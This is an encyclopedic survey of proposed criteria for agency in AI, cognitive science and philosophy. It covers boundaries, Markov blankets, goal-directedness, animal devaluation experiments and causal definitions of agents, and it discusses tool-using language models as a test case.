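# Criteria for agency in AI and cognitive science

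## The question, the basic terms and the test cases

In artificial intelligence, cognitive science and philosophy, an agent is a system that acts, rather than one to which things merely happen. Humans, most animals and some robots are the standard examples, but there is no agreement on what makes them agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* distinguishes two senses of the word. In the very broad sense, any two things in causal contact act on each other, so agency is virtually everywhere. The narrower sense, which is usual in philosophy, covers only intentional action. Bacteria, insects, robots and software mostly fall somewhere between the two.

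Researchers have proposed several marks of an agent: having a boundary of its own, being goal-directed, controlling future states of its surroundings, and planning. A system is goal-directed if it behaves as it does because of the outcome its behaviour tends to bring about, and it plans if it chooses actions by working out their consequences beforehand. Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, treats perception and action as two ways of keeping a system's predictions and observations in agreement. It offers a more specific proposal, that an agent is a system whose model of the world includes what its own actions would bring about in the future.

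It is hard to define agency in a way that includes a bacterium swimming up a sugar gradient but excludes a thermostat holding a room at 20 degrees. Each senses one quantity and responds in a way that changes what it senses next, so a definition broad enough to include the bacterium tends to include the thermostat. Conditions added to exclude the thermostat, such as beliefs or explicit reasoning, tend to exclude the bacterium and many animals too.

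Wooldridge and Jennings (1994), in *Agent Theories, Architectures, and Languages*, considered one definition of agency that proved too broad and another that proved too narrow. The first required autonomy and rationality, meaning that a system operates without outside intervention and maximises its performance by some measure, but a transistor meets both conditions. The second reserved the word "agent" for "high-level" systems, which use symbolic representations and perhaps explicit logical reasoning. This excludes transistors and thermostats, but also Rodney Brooks's robots, which performed tasks that were impressive at the time without such reasoning.

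At least one proposal counts bacteria as agents but not thermostats. In a 2009 account summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Barandiaran and colleagues require an agent to regulate its own exchange with the environment and to maintain itself by metabolism. These requirements also exclude every existing robot and program, whatever it can do. Whether that is a flaw in the account or a discovery about agency depends on whether self-maintenance has anything to do with acting.

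### The loop of observation and action

Most of the technical literature starts from a loop in which a system receives an observation and produces an action, the action changes the surroundings, and the changed surroundings supply the next observation. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's standard AI textbook, illustrates this loop with a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, A and B.

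The *state* is everything that matters about this world at a given moment: where the cleaner is, whether A is dirty and whether B is dirty. That makes eight possible states. The *actions* are to move left, move right, suck, or do nothing. The *observation* covers only part of the state. The cleaner detects which square it is in and whether that square is dirty, so there are four possible observations. When it is in B and B is clean, it observes the same thing whether or not A is dirty.

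A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each situation. One simple policy here is to suck if the current square is dirty and otherwise move to the other one. In general, the situation has to include the past, because without memory the cleaner has no record of having already dealt with A. Russell and Norvig therefore define the agent function over the whole history of observations. A table of this function soon becomes unmanageable, since histories of ten observations alone would need over a million rows, including those that cannot occur. A one-line program can produce the same behaviour as the table. The textbook distinguishes the function, which describes a system's behaviour from outside, from the program, which runs inside it. Some criteria of agency concern the function and others concern the program, and many disagreements come from mixing the two kinds.

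*Reward* is a number that measures how well things are going. Suppose the cleaner earns one point per clean square at each step, for 1,000 steps, and starts in A with both squares dirty. Under the simple policy, it sucks, moves and sucks again. It scores 1, 1 and 2 for these steps and 2 for every later step, for a total of 1,998. If it moves to B first, it scores 0, 1, 1 and then 2 for every later step, for a total of 1,996.

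A *world model* is an internal structure from which a system can derive what would follow from its actions, for instance that sucking in a dirty A leaves A clean. A cleaner with such a model could plan by running through both sequences before moving, comparing their scores of 1,998 and 1,996, and choosing to suck first. The one-line rule gets the same score without a model. A system that had learned this rule from past rewards would be *model-free*, meaning that it acts on stored values or habits without working out consequences. Under these conditions, an observer could not tell the two systems apart by their behavior.

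The two behave differently if each move now carries a one-point penalty. The simple rule keeps the cleaner moving back and forth between two clean squares, so it loses half the points it earns. A planner that has the penalty in its model and remembers that both squares are clean stays where it is.

These terms aren't enough to determine what counts as an agent, because the loop fits almost anything. Russell and Norvig say that one could view a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4" when given "2 + 2 =", but they think this would hardly help anyone understand the calculator.

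### The classic definitions

Russell and Norvig's definition of an agent is the most permissive in common use. It covers anything that can be regarded as sensing its surroundings through sensors and acting on them through actuators, such as hands, motors or a screen. Roli's *Intelligent agents*, a set of teaching slides based on their textbook, lists thermostats alongside humans and robots. The textbook presents the definition as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents. Although people do use it to make that division, it is a little unfair to criticise it for doing so badly.

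Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, described a weak and a strong notion of agency, both for computer systems only. The weak notion requires autonomy (operating without direct intervention and with some control over one's own actions and internal state), social ability (interacting with other agents through some communication language), reactivity (responding in good time to changes in the environment) and pro-activeness (taking the initiative towards a goal, not only responding). Of these, a thermostat most plainly lacks pro-activeness. Social ability is an odd requirement outside software engineering, since a solitary robot on Mars would fail it. The strong notion adds that designers conceive of or build the system in terms usually applied to people, such as knowledge, belief, intention and obligation, so agency in this sense depends partly on how engineers think about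 their product.

Franklin and Graesser (1996) proposed a more careful definition in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* They noticed that every program is an agent under Russell and Norvig's definition if "environment" means whatever supplies input and receives output. By their definition, an autonomous agent belongs to some environment, which it keeps sensing and acting on. It acts to further its own agenda, and its actions affect what it will sense later. A payroll program does not qualify, because its output does not normally alter its later input and because it runs once and then sits idle until someone calls it again. A spell checker run on a finished document fails for the same reasons, but one that corrects text as someone types might qualify.

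Franklin and Graesser grant that a thermostat and a bacterium both satisfy every clause of their definition. They also accept that agency is relative to an environment, so a robot with only cameras for sensors stops being an agent in the dark. The weak word in their definition is "own", and anyone who wants to exclude thermostats will start there. An agenda counts as the system's own whether evolution produced it or a designer put it there, so the temperature a householder sets on the dial becomes the thermostat's agenda.

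Philosophers started from human action. On what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the standard conception, which goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, an agent is a being that can act intentionally. If you turn on the light and unintentionally alert a burglar, alerting him is still something you do, because the same event is intentional under the description "turning on the light". The standard theory, built on Davidson's work, adds a causal account, on which an action is intentional when mental states that make sense of it, typically a desire for some end and a belief about how to reach it, cause it in the right way. The theory's greatest difficulty has been explaining "in the right way". In Davidson's example, a climber wants to be rid of the weight of a man on his rope and believes that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his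 grip loosens. His desire and belief have caused the movement, but he has not acted.

This theory handles thermostats easily but has difficulty with animals. Davidson held that the relevant attitudes require language and that only humans therefore have them. On that view, a dog digging for a bone is not an agent. Others ascribe beliefs and desires to animals wherever that best explains what the animals do, which would make the dog an agent but probably not the bacterium. A defender can also say that the theory describes one central kind of agency and leaves room for simpler kinds. This is reasonable, but it leaves the original question to other theories. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, similarly complains that philosophy tends to take human intentional action as the model case, which makes it hard to say anything positive about more elementary forms.

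### What a criterion can be

A "criterion" of agency can mean a condition that makes something an agent, a dimension along which agency comes in degrees, or a sign by which an observer detects it. Planning has been used in all three ways. In *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, Bent (2025) makes it a condition, so that a system that does not pursue its objectives through multi-step planning is not an agent. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), a database of deployed systems, treats long-term planning as one of four properties that a system may have to a greater or lesser degree. The others are directness of impact, goal-directedness and the ability to reach a goal without precise instructions. An experimenter who sees an animal avoid a dead end it has never entered takes the detour as a sign of planning, though the animal may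 not have planned it.

A sign can be present without the thing it indicates. Russell and Norvig describe the dung beetle, which looks as if it is carrying out a plan when it digs a nest, lays its eggs and fetches a ball of dung to plug the entrance. If someone takes the ball away on the journey, the beetle continues and makes the motions of plugging the nest without it.

Conditions for agency are also easy to confuse with dimensions along which agents vary. Bent sets three minimum requirements: a lasting effect on the environment, goal-directed behaviour and a persistent record of the environment's state. Bent then grades the systems that meet them along five dimensions, including learning. Yet Bent treats learning as a condition by excluding static expert systems partly because they do not learn, while admitting a household vacuum robot that, by Bent's own description, cannot improve with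 experience either.

Another view is that the search for a condition for agency is misguided. Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, treats attributing agency as choosing a model, to be judged by how well it predicts. His opening example is a slime mould, a single cell that finds the shortest way through a maze to food and, when researchers cut that route, quickly finds the next best. He says a control theorist sees feedback and minimal agency, a developmental biologist sees a prime example of goal-directedness, a computer scientist sees optimisation without real agency, and a cognitive scientist sees probably no agency at all. This is a fair picture of the disciplines, but part of their disagreement is about the mould itself, since Hallgren also says that their models predict different things, for example about whether the mould carries anything over from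 one maze to the next. Experiments can settle such questions.

### Six test cases

Definitions of agency are easiest to judge on cases where they disagree. The simplest case is the thermostat, which senses one quantity, operates one switch, and has no memory or model of the room. The bacterium *Escherichia coli* has a control loop that is hardly more complex. It swims in straight runs broken by random tumbles, and it compares the current sugar concentration with that of a few seconds ago. When the concentration is rising, it delays the next tumble, so over many runs it drifts towards the source without a map.

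A rat that has learned to press a lever for food may, after long training, keep pressing even when it no longer wants the food. Its behaviour is then model-free. Earlier in training, or in another setting, the same rat will stop pressing once the food loses its value. If planning is a criterion for agency, we need to specify whether it applies to the animal or to the single act, because the answers can differ.

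A chess program that searches ahead generates its legal moves, the possible replies to each, and the replies to those. It scores the position at the end of each line and plays the move that leads to the best score against the opponent's strongest replies. The rules of chess give it a perfect model of its world, but that world is only a board of 64 squares, and a programmer chose its goal.

A route planner also looks far ahead, through hundreds of junctions, but it only returns a route and leaves the driving to someone else. Like the payroll program, it fails Franklin and Graesser's test. It plans without acting, the opposite of the bacterium. The verdict is less clear when the planner uses live traffic data. If enough drivers follow its advice, its answers change its later input, although it ignores this effect when it computes each route.

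The last case is a language model, a system trained to continue text, with and without tools. Without tools, it turns a prompt into a reply, and a person decides what to do with the reply. Bent rules out simple chatbots because they typically have no real effect on their environment and keep no lasting record of its state. With tools, a surrounding program carries out the commands the model writes, such as a web search or a change to a file, and feeds the results back to the model as new text. Bent considers this an edge case that depends on the implementation. The trained network can be the same in both versions. If the tools make the difference, the candidate for agency is the whole assembly of model, surrounding program and tools. Casper and colleagues take this approach in their index, which lists 67 such systems and leaves out the language models themselves.

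## Boundary and source of action

To say that a system acts, one has to say where the system ends and its surroundings begin, and what makes a movement the system's own doing, since a falling stone moves without acting. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde address both questions in *Defining Agency* (2009). They start from a description they expect to be uncontroversial: an agent is a system doing something by itself, in some environment, according to a goal or norm. They break this down into three conditions, individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity, and consider each necessary for agency and the three together sufficient.

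### Individuality, asymmetry and norms

*Individuality* means that the system distinguishes itself from its surroundings, without needing an observer to do so. Gas in a container doesn't meet this criterion, because the container sets its limits. Neither does a "workplace" made up of a desk, a lamp and a computer, because they form a unit only when someone finds it useful to group them. A living cell does meet it. Its chemical reactions produce its membrane and the membrane holds the reactions together, so neither would last long without the other.

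*Interactional asymmetry* means that the system is the active source of its interaction with its environment. Supplying the energy is a poor criterion for this, because a gliding bird steers with slight movements of its wings while the wind carries it. Measuring how well changes in the system predict later changes in its surroundings also works badly, because it barely distinguishes a person who dives off a cliff from one who falls by accident. After the first split second, gravity and air resistance govern both descents, so their statistics are nearly the same.

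Barandiaran and colleagues settle for a weaker relation, which they call modulation. S is the state of the system, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions under which the two interact:

dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q

In the first two equations, system and environment each change in a way that depends on both. The third equation adds an asymmetry, because during some interval T the system changes p, one of the conditions of the interaction. For example, the diver changes such a condition by pushing off from solid ground into free fall. A cell that takes in water by passive osmosis and a kitten warmed by its mother both benefit from an interaction, but neither changes its conditions.

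A thermostat arguably modulates its interaction with the room whenever it switches the heating on, so this requirement alone does not exclude it. A technical weakness, which Barandiaran and colleagues admit, is that the asymmetry can depend on whether a modeller treats something as a condition of the interaction or as one more variable in it, and the modeller can often choose either.

*Normativity* means that the interaction can succeed or fail by a standard that comes from the system. Parkinson's tremors originate in a person's body but serve none of that person's norms, so they are not actions. A cell can fail, unlike a planet following the laws of physics, because its reactions have to run in a certain way for it to keep existing. Some surroundings are therefore good or bad for the cell, whatever anyone thinks. A bacterium swimming up a sugar gradient meets all three conditions.

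Under the full definition, a system is an agent with respect to a particular way of interacting with its environment if and only if it meets two requirements. First, it must be a network of processes, each of which depends on another in the network, supports another, and would run down in isolation, and the network as a whole must depend on conditions in its environment. Second, the system must alter the constraints on the interaction in ways that help to keep some of its processes going.

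Metabolism is the clearest example of such a network, but Barandiaran and colleagues also allow the processes to be patterns of neural activity or social habits. Tomczyk, in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, argues from this that groups, and combinations of people and machines, can be autonomous agents. This broader view is also relevant to the rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants. The pressing does nothing for the rat's metabolism, but it may sustain the habit, and a habit that sustains itself could in principle supply its own norm.

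On this account, agency takes time, because a system can regulate itself only if it has time to compensate between a disturbance and its harmful effect. Barandiaran and colleagues add that we should describe space and time as they are for the system. For *E. coli* there is only one quantity that rises and falls, and nothing that represents distance. Honeybees may find their way back to the hive by restoring a sequence of stored views, which gives them the order of places but not the distances between them. Some insects, birds and mammals also use distances, and humans add symbols such as maps and calendars. Barandiaran and colleagues think these steps coincide with more complex forms of agency, though they say this part of their analysis is less rigorous than the rest.

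### Must an agent make itself?

The requirement that a system produce its own identity and norms excludes most artefacts. Barandiaran and colleagues say that a system which only optimises a function fixed from outside should not count even as a model of agency. This rules out chess programs as well as thermostats.

Their argument about identity is a regress. If a robot is one thing only because an observer treats it as one, then something must make the observer one thing. If that is a second observer, the same question arises again, so eventually some being must individuate itself. This is convincing, but it shows only that some beings individuate themselves. It doesn't rule out that such beings could build a robot, decide where its boundary lies, and be right that the robot acts.

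The argument about norms is better. If the standard of success belongs only to the householder, a cold room is a problem for the householder and not for the thermostat. Whether the system has anything at stake matters more than where the norm came from. Barandiaran and colleagues accept that people adopt norms from society, but count these norms as the person's own because success or failure has some effect on the person. A thermostat carries on in the same way whether or not the room gets warm, so it has nothing at stake even if, as Franklin and Graesser allow, its agenda can come from its designer.

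Nave (2022), in *Every body's gotta eat*, tests the idea on a harder case, the control centre of Britain's electricity grid. The centre keeps the network at 400 kilovolts by forecasting demand and calling up reserves. If the centre failed, the blackout would reach it too once its backup generators ran out. Its activity therefore depends, weakly, on its own success. But its wires and transistors would survive the blackout, and it could resume as before when the power returned. A bacterium cut off from energy falls apart for good, because the activity that stopped had also been rebuilding its enzymes and membrane.

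The usual definition in the enactive tradition, to which Barandiaran and colleagues belong, requires a closed network of fragile processes. Nave thinks this does not capture the difference, because the processes in the planet's water cycle also depend on one another. Nave instead requires a closed network of *constraints*, which are structures that channel a flow of energy and are rebuilt by that flow.

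The repair distinguishes the bacterium from the control centre much more clearly. Oddly, it also implies that a robot that constantly had to rebuild its own parts would be closer to being an agent than a sturdier robot that did the same jobs equally well. Defenders of the enactive view can accept this because they define agency by how a system is organised, not by what it can do. Anyone who wants the word "agent" to help predict behaviour will find it hard to accept.

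### Markov blankets

A second approach defines the boundary statistically. Judea Pearl introduced the Markov blanket in 1988 for reasoning with networks of uncertain variables. A Markov blanket of a variable is a set of other variables that, once known, leaves the rest of the network with no further information about it. In a network where arrows run from causes ("parents") to effects ("children"), the smallest blanket of a variable consists of its parents, its children, and its children's other parents.

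Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, illustrate a Markov blanket with a burglar alarm. A burglar's movement can set off the alarm, and a neighbour, John, may telephone the owner if it rings. John also has tinnitus and sometimes calls when there was no alarm. The blanket of "John calls" is the alarm and his tinnitus. Once the owner knows the state of both, news of a burglar does not change the probability that John will call.

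The blanket of "movement" contains burglar, cat, alarm and power surge. The surge is included because it carries information about movement once the alarm is known, although neither causes the other. Suppose that movement and surges each occur on one night in ten, independently, and that the alarm rings exactly when at least one of them does. The alarm then rings on 19% of nights, and on those nights the probability of movement is 0.10/0.19, or about 53%. If the owner learns that there was also a surge, the probability drops back to 10%, because the surge already explains the alarm. If there was no surge, it rises to 100%.

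Karl Friston's free energy principle, the theory behind active inference, uses the same idea to say what a thing is. Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, divide the world into internal states μ, external states η, and a blanket made up of sensory states s and active states a. The blanket condition is

p(μ, η | s, a) = p(μ | s, a) · p(η | s, a)

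Once the sensory and active states, which together form the Markov blanket, are known, the external states give no further information about the internal states, or the internal about the external. External states do not directly influence active states, and internal states do not directly influence sensory ones. In a bacterium, the cell surface can serve as the sensory states and the protein filaments beneath it as the active states. Friston and colleagues explicitly stipulate that a "thing" is whatever has a Markov blanket. They then argue that any thing whose long-run statistics stay constant can be described as inferring what lies outside it by minimising free energy.

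If this works, it supplies a boundary without appealing to metabolism or to an observer's purposes. The division into sensory and active states also gives a simple way to distinguish what a system undergoes from what it does.

### A border or a modelling device?

Bruineberg and colleagues object that much of the literature on the free energy principle treats the Markov blanket, a modelling device, as a physical border. They use "Pearl blanket" for the modelling device, which identifies the variables a modeller needs to consult, and "Friston blanket" for the physical border. They argue that the success of Pearl blankets gives no support to Friston blankets.

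Bruineberg and colleagues' main example is a simulation that Friston published in 2013. Particles move through a fluid and affect one another at short range until they form a blob. Friston took the eight most densely connected particles as the internal states and traced their parents, children and co-parents to find the blanket. The blanket particles form a ring around the eight, much like a cell membrane. Bruineberg and colleagues point out that this result depends heavily on the modeller's choices. The choice of eight particles was largely arbitrary. Friston counted electrochemical influences between particles but ignored the simulation's Newtonian forces, and a different threshold for counting a connection would have produced a different network. Since the forces act only at short range, the blanket would also be expected to surround the internal states.

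They also construct a case in which the blanket falls in the wrong place. A doctor's hammer and a command from the patient's brain can both make the patient's leg kick by activating neurons in the spine. If the command is the internal state, its blanket includes the spinal neurons and also the hammer, because the hammer is another cause of their activity, just as the power surge belonged to the blanket of "movement". The hammer then becomes part of the patient's boundary. A modeller can avoid this by adding the tendon and nerve between the hammer and the spine, but then the boundary depends on how much detail the model includes.

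The hammer example is a weaker objection than it looks, because Friston and colleagues had already written that the rule about parents and children does not carry over directly to systems that change over time. That caveat is a problem for the 2013 simulation, which used the rule. The objection about dependence on detail is harder to answer, because someone also has to choose the variables for equations of motion.

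Some of the published responses partly concede this point. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, accept that it is dangerous to draw conclusions about real borders from a blanket that is only a tool, but they see a continuum between the two readings rather than a sharp division. *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022) locates the blanket "in the eye of the beholder", but the beholder can be the system itself. A thinking system needs to represent its own boundary to work out what its actions cause. This is close to the enactive demand that a system draw its own boundary, except that the system draws it in a model rather than in lipids and proteins. *The emperor has no blanket!* (2022) goes further than Bruineberg and colleagues and argues that Friston blankets, even if one accepts them, cannot serve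 the purpose the theory needs them for.

The mathematics has also been disputed. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, found that Friston's papers define a blanket in two ways. One definition requires that inside and outside influence each other only through the blanket, never directly. The other is the statistical condition given above. They proved by counterexample that a system can satisfy either definition without the other.

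Two rooms that exchange heat only with the corridor between them don't warm each other directly, but their temperatures are still statistically dependent given the corridor's present temperature, because both were affected by its past temperature. If the corridor is cool now but one room is still warm, the corridor was probably warmer an hour ago, so the other room is probably warm too.

Biehl and colleagues also showed that the original central lemma of the theory, taken at face value, is false even when both conditions hold. Later papers make a stronger assumption. Combined with the condition on direct influence, it arranges the four kinds of state in a chain in which sensory states no longer act directly on internal ones, so it is doubtful that they should be called "sensory". Biehl and colleagues note that their results do not show that the general idea is worthless, and do not apply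 to models that simply assume an agent that minimises free energy.

Friston and colleagues replied that some of the observations were correct but that none overturned the principle. They agreed that neither condition implies the other in general, and said that the principle applies only to sparsely connected systems that satisfy both, a restriction that early papers had not made explicit. They treat the chain as a special case that may be common where influences are short-range, as in a simple cell. This is a fair defence of the theorem, but it means that anyone using the theorem in a theory of agency has to check whether each particular animal or robot has a blanket.

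Raja and colleagues argued in 2021 that the free energy principle cannot cover some interesting systems because they have no Markov blanket. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) defends the principle with a result that the probability of finding a blanket approaches one in systems with very many variables. The result concerns "soft" blankets, which let some influence leak through. This may preserve the principle's generality, but if nearly every large system contains a blanket, having one is little evidence that a system is an agent. Requiring a system to minimise free energy as well still does not exclude enough. Bruineberg and colleagues cite an analysis in which even the Watt governor, a device with spinning weights that steadies the speed of a steam engine, minimises free energy.

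### Agency relative to a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that agency as a whole, including the boundary, depends on a modeller's choices. They adapt the conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues into four: a system must have a boundary, be the source of its actions, have a goal, and adapt its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. They argue that deciding whether a system meets each condition requires a prior choice, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

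They begin with the boundary. Niels Bohr observed that a stick in someone's hand can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. In a learning program, one can draw the line around the whole neural network or around its last few layers only, and quantities such as the best policy can change as a result. (The same choice arises for a language model with tools.)

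To illustrate the source of action, Abel and colleagues contrast a bird flapping its wings with a wall that a wrecking ball knocks down. The wall's movement originates in the ball and its operator. There is a formal test for finding agents in a diagram of causes and effects, but two plausible choices of variables for the diagram can give different results, one with an agent and one without.

Goals are a problematic criterion for agency because they are too easy to attribute. A broken thermostat that always sends the signal for 20 degrees behaves as if its goal were to send that signal, and a rock behaves as if it wanted to roll downhill. In a well-known mathematical version of the problem, a reward that is always zero is consistent with any behaviour, because every action is then optimal. Ruling out such goals as meaningless requires a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations.

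Whether a system is adaptive depends on what counts as a change. A fixed policy can give a different action for each input, but it always gives the same action for the same input. Such a policy is adaptive if any variation in output counts, but not if the policy itself has to change.

Abel and colleagues conclude that agency, which requires all four conditions, also depends on the frame. They call their argument purely philosophical and offer no formal definition of a frame and no proof. As it stands, the argument establishes less than the paper's title suggests. They claim only that two plausible choices give different answers about the source of action in some cases, and their claim about adaptivity covers only "many" systems. A system may still count as an agent in every reasonable frame, or in none. Even if whether a system meets each condition varies by frame, whether it meets all four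 may not. For example, a rock that fails at least one condition in every frame is not an agent in any of them.

The word "frame" suggests a comparison with velocity. A passenger can be at rest relative to a train and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the ground. Each frame gives one correct answer for the passenger's velocity. A rule converts velocities from one frame to another, and observers in all frames agree on certain facts, such as whether two trains collide.

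Agency partly resembles velocity. Once a frame specifies the boundary, the variables and the standards for goals and adaptation, the observer no longer decides whether the thermostat qualifies as an agent. Some facts also hold in every frame, such as the fact that holding a match to the thermostat's sensor turns the heating off. Velocity can be converted between frames, but Abel and colleagues give no rule for calculating the verdict on agency in one frame from the verdict in another.

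The four choices also differ in kind. Choosing a boundary or a set of variables is somewhat like choosing a frame in physics, because it settles what one is describing. Deciding which goals are "meaningful", or how much change counts as adaptation, is more like deciding how tall a person must be to count as tall. People can disagree about who is tall and still agree on everyone's height. Whether a system counts as an agent may likewise depend on a threshold, but there may be underlying quantities that do not, such as how strongly the system's outputs depend on its inputs once the boundary is fixed.

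Some frames are better than others. Abel and colleagues call the choices arbitrary, but they also suggest that one might select frames by how well they predict or explain. A diagram that leaves out the wrecking ball will give wrong predictions about when walls fall, which is a reason to reject it. The choice of frame is therefore open to criticism and not purely arbitrary.

The enactive view offers another way to select a frame, which Abel and colleagues do not examine. Barandiaran and colleagues would draw the boundary around processes that keep one another going. An experimenter can look for these by stopping one process and observing which others run down. A starved bacterium disintegrates wherever the observer has drawn the boundary, whereas a thermostat stays intact when its power is switched off.

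Barandiaran and colleagues expect most natural agents to contain several self-maintaining networks, including metabolic, immune, neural and social ones, which can share the same material. They therefore define a system as an agent only with respect to a particular interaction with its environment. In one person, for example, the network that fights off an infection may have a different boundary from the one that maintains a habit.

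## Goal-directedness and the tests for it

Drawing a boundary around a system settles which movements belong to it, but not whether they have a purpose. A goal-directed system behaves as it does because of the outcome it tends to bring about. That outcome comes after the behaviour and can't cause it in the ordinary way, so something present in the system has to stand in for the outcome.

### Purpose as feedback

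In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow proposed that negative feedback explains goal-directed behavior. A system with negative feedback detects how far it is from a target state and acts to reduce the difference. A torpedo that steers by the sound of a ship turns left when the sound is stronger on the left, and keeps correcting until it hits. The difference in sound exists before each turn, so the turn can be explained without a future event causing it. The proposal became one of the founding ideas of cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines.

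The standard objection is that a thermostat has a purpose by this definition, though not everyone regards that as a flaw. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) note in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* that some writers count thermostats and guided torpedoes as agents, while others hold that these devices behave in some ways as if they were agents but are not.

A less familiar problem is that the target may not exist. Someone can look in the fridge for milk that has run out, but there is no milk for them to get closer to. A plausible reply is that they are reducing the difference between their situation and one they have in mind. But this requires a representation of the goal and a belief about how to reach it, and the feedback definition was meant to avoid both.

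### Rats and unwanted food

In 1990, the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed two criteria for identifying such beliefs and desires in animals that cannot report them. The desire criterion requires an action to depend on whether the animal currently wants the outcome, and the belief criterion requires it to depend on whether the action brings about the outcome. To test each criterion, an experimenter changes the relevant fact and observes whether the animal's behaviour changes too.

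*Outcome devaluation* is the experiment for desire. In a version that Christopher Adams and Dickinson published in 1981, rats pressed a lever for one kind of food and received another kind for free. The experimenters then made each rat averse to one of the foods by following that food with an injection of lithium chloride, which causes nausea. When the rats next had access to the lever, the group averse to the food they had worked for pressed it less than the group averse to the free food. General sickness or a dislike of the apparatus could not explain the difference, because both groups had been ill equally often.

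The final test takes place without food. If pressing still produced the food, a rat could learn during the test that pressing now leads to something unpleasant. Without food, it can only combine two things it learned separately, that pressing produces this food and that this food makes it ill. In a recent version of the procedure, described in *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, rats ate one food for 15 minutes and then received lithium chloride, and on another day they ate a second food and received harmless saline. The experimenters repeated this two-day cycle five times. In *Inhibition of vascular adhesion protein 1 protects dopamine neurons*, the test consisted of ten minutes with the lever and no reward. Experimenters can also let the animals eat their fill of the food instead of poisoning them. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed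 mice*, mice with limited training pressed less after 45 minutes of free access to the flavour they normally worked for than after the same time with a different flavour.

According to *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, Adams and others also repeatedly found that rats respond to devaluation after moderate training but not after extensive training. The usual interpretation is that the rat at first presses to get food and later presses out of habit.

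Later experiments show that this is not a general law. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* reports that rats responded to devaluation after 16 training sessions but not after two or eight. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, where each trial began when the lever appeared, rats were sensitive to devaluation after one session but soon became insensitive. Rats that pressed for alcohol in *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* were still sensitive as a group after at least 100 sessions, though some individuals became less sensitive and others more. The amount of training is therefore a poor guide to whether an action is goal-directed, and finding out requires a devaluation test.

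The test also applies to individual actions rather than to whole animals. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure*, rats that had become averse to a food pressed the lever for it as much as other rats did, but they less often visited the tray where the food arrived. The aversion had clearly taken hold, but it affected only one of the two movements. Whether a rat is goal-directed therefore depends on which of its movements is being tested.

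The test for belief is *contingency degradation*. Suppose a rat has a 5% chance of getting food in any second when it presses, and no chance otherwise. The experimenter then adds free food, with the same 5% chance in every second without a press. Food follows a press as often as before, but pressing no longer makes food more likely. A rat that presses because it believes pressing produces food should slow down, and rats generally do. If food had merely strengthened a habit of pressing, the rat should carry on, because food still follows its presses.

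In an experiment published in 1986, Wayne Hershberger placed chicks in front of a food bowl that moved in the same direction as they did, at twice their speed. The bowl moved away when a chick ran towards it and would have caught up with a chick that walked away. The chicks kept chasing it. By the belief criterion, their approach was not goal-directed, although in a farmyard it would have looked like a clear example of pursuing a goal.

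*E. coli* seems to fail a natural analogue of the devaluation test. In 1969 Julius Adler showed that the bacterium swims towards some chemicals that resemble its food but that it cannot digest. It is pursuing its goal badly if that goal is nourishment, but it has made no mistake if the goal is simply to be where the concentration is high. Failing a devaluation test therefore shows only that a system is not directed at the particular outcome the experimenter devalued.

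### Systems that would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea behind these experiments into a definition that applies to any system: an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm, for example, would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow of water as well as any valve, but it isn't an agent under this definition because it would stay as it is if someone widened the pipe.

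In the main example, a mouse is in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so it goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand square with probability 0.1. The mouse therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 if it chooses right, and 0.30 if it chooses left.

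Suppose someone changes the ice so that the mouse usually slips and goes where it intended with a probability of only 0.25. The two figures swap, and a mouse that wants the cheese and knows about the ice will aim left to end up on the right. Hershberger's chicks faced much the same problem.

Kenton and colleagues represent this with a causal graph of the mouse's choice D, its resulting position X, and U, which is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if not. Arrows run from D to X and from X to U. The graph also has a second layer, which contains a variable called a *mechanism* for each of these three. The mechanism of X is the slipperiness of the ice, the mechanism of U is where the cheese tends to be, and the mechanism of D is the mouse's decision rule. To find the arrows, an experimenter holds all but two variables fixed, changes one of those two and checks whether the other responds. If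 the decision rule responds to how slippery the ice is and where the cheese tends to be, arrows run from the mechanisms of X and U to the mechanism of D. These arrows run from the consequences back to the choice, opposite to the arrows from D to X to U.

An additional step separates what the mouse wants from what it uses to get it. The experimenter makes the mouse's chance of getting cheese independent of where it ends up. The mouse then stops adapting to the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. Its response to the mechanism of U does not depend on any further effect of the cheese, so the procedure labels U as the mouse's utility. The procedure labels D as a decision if the mouse also stops adapting when its choice has no effects at all.

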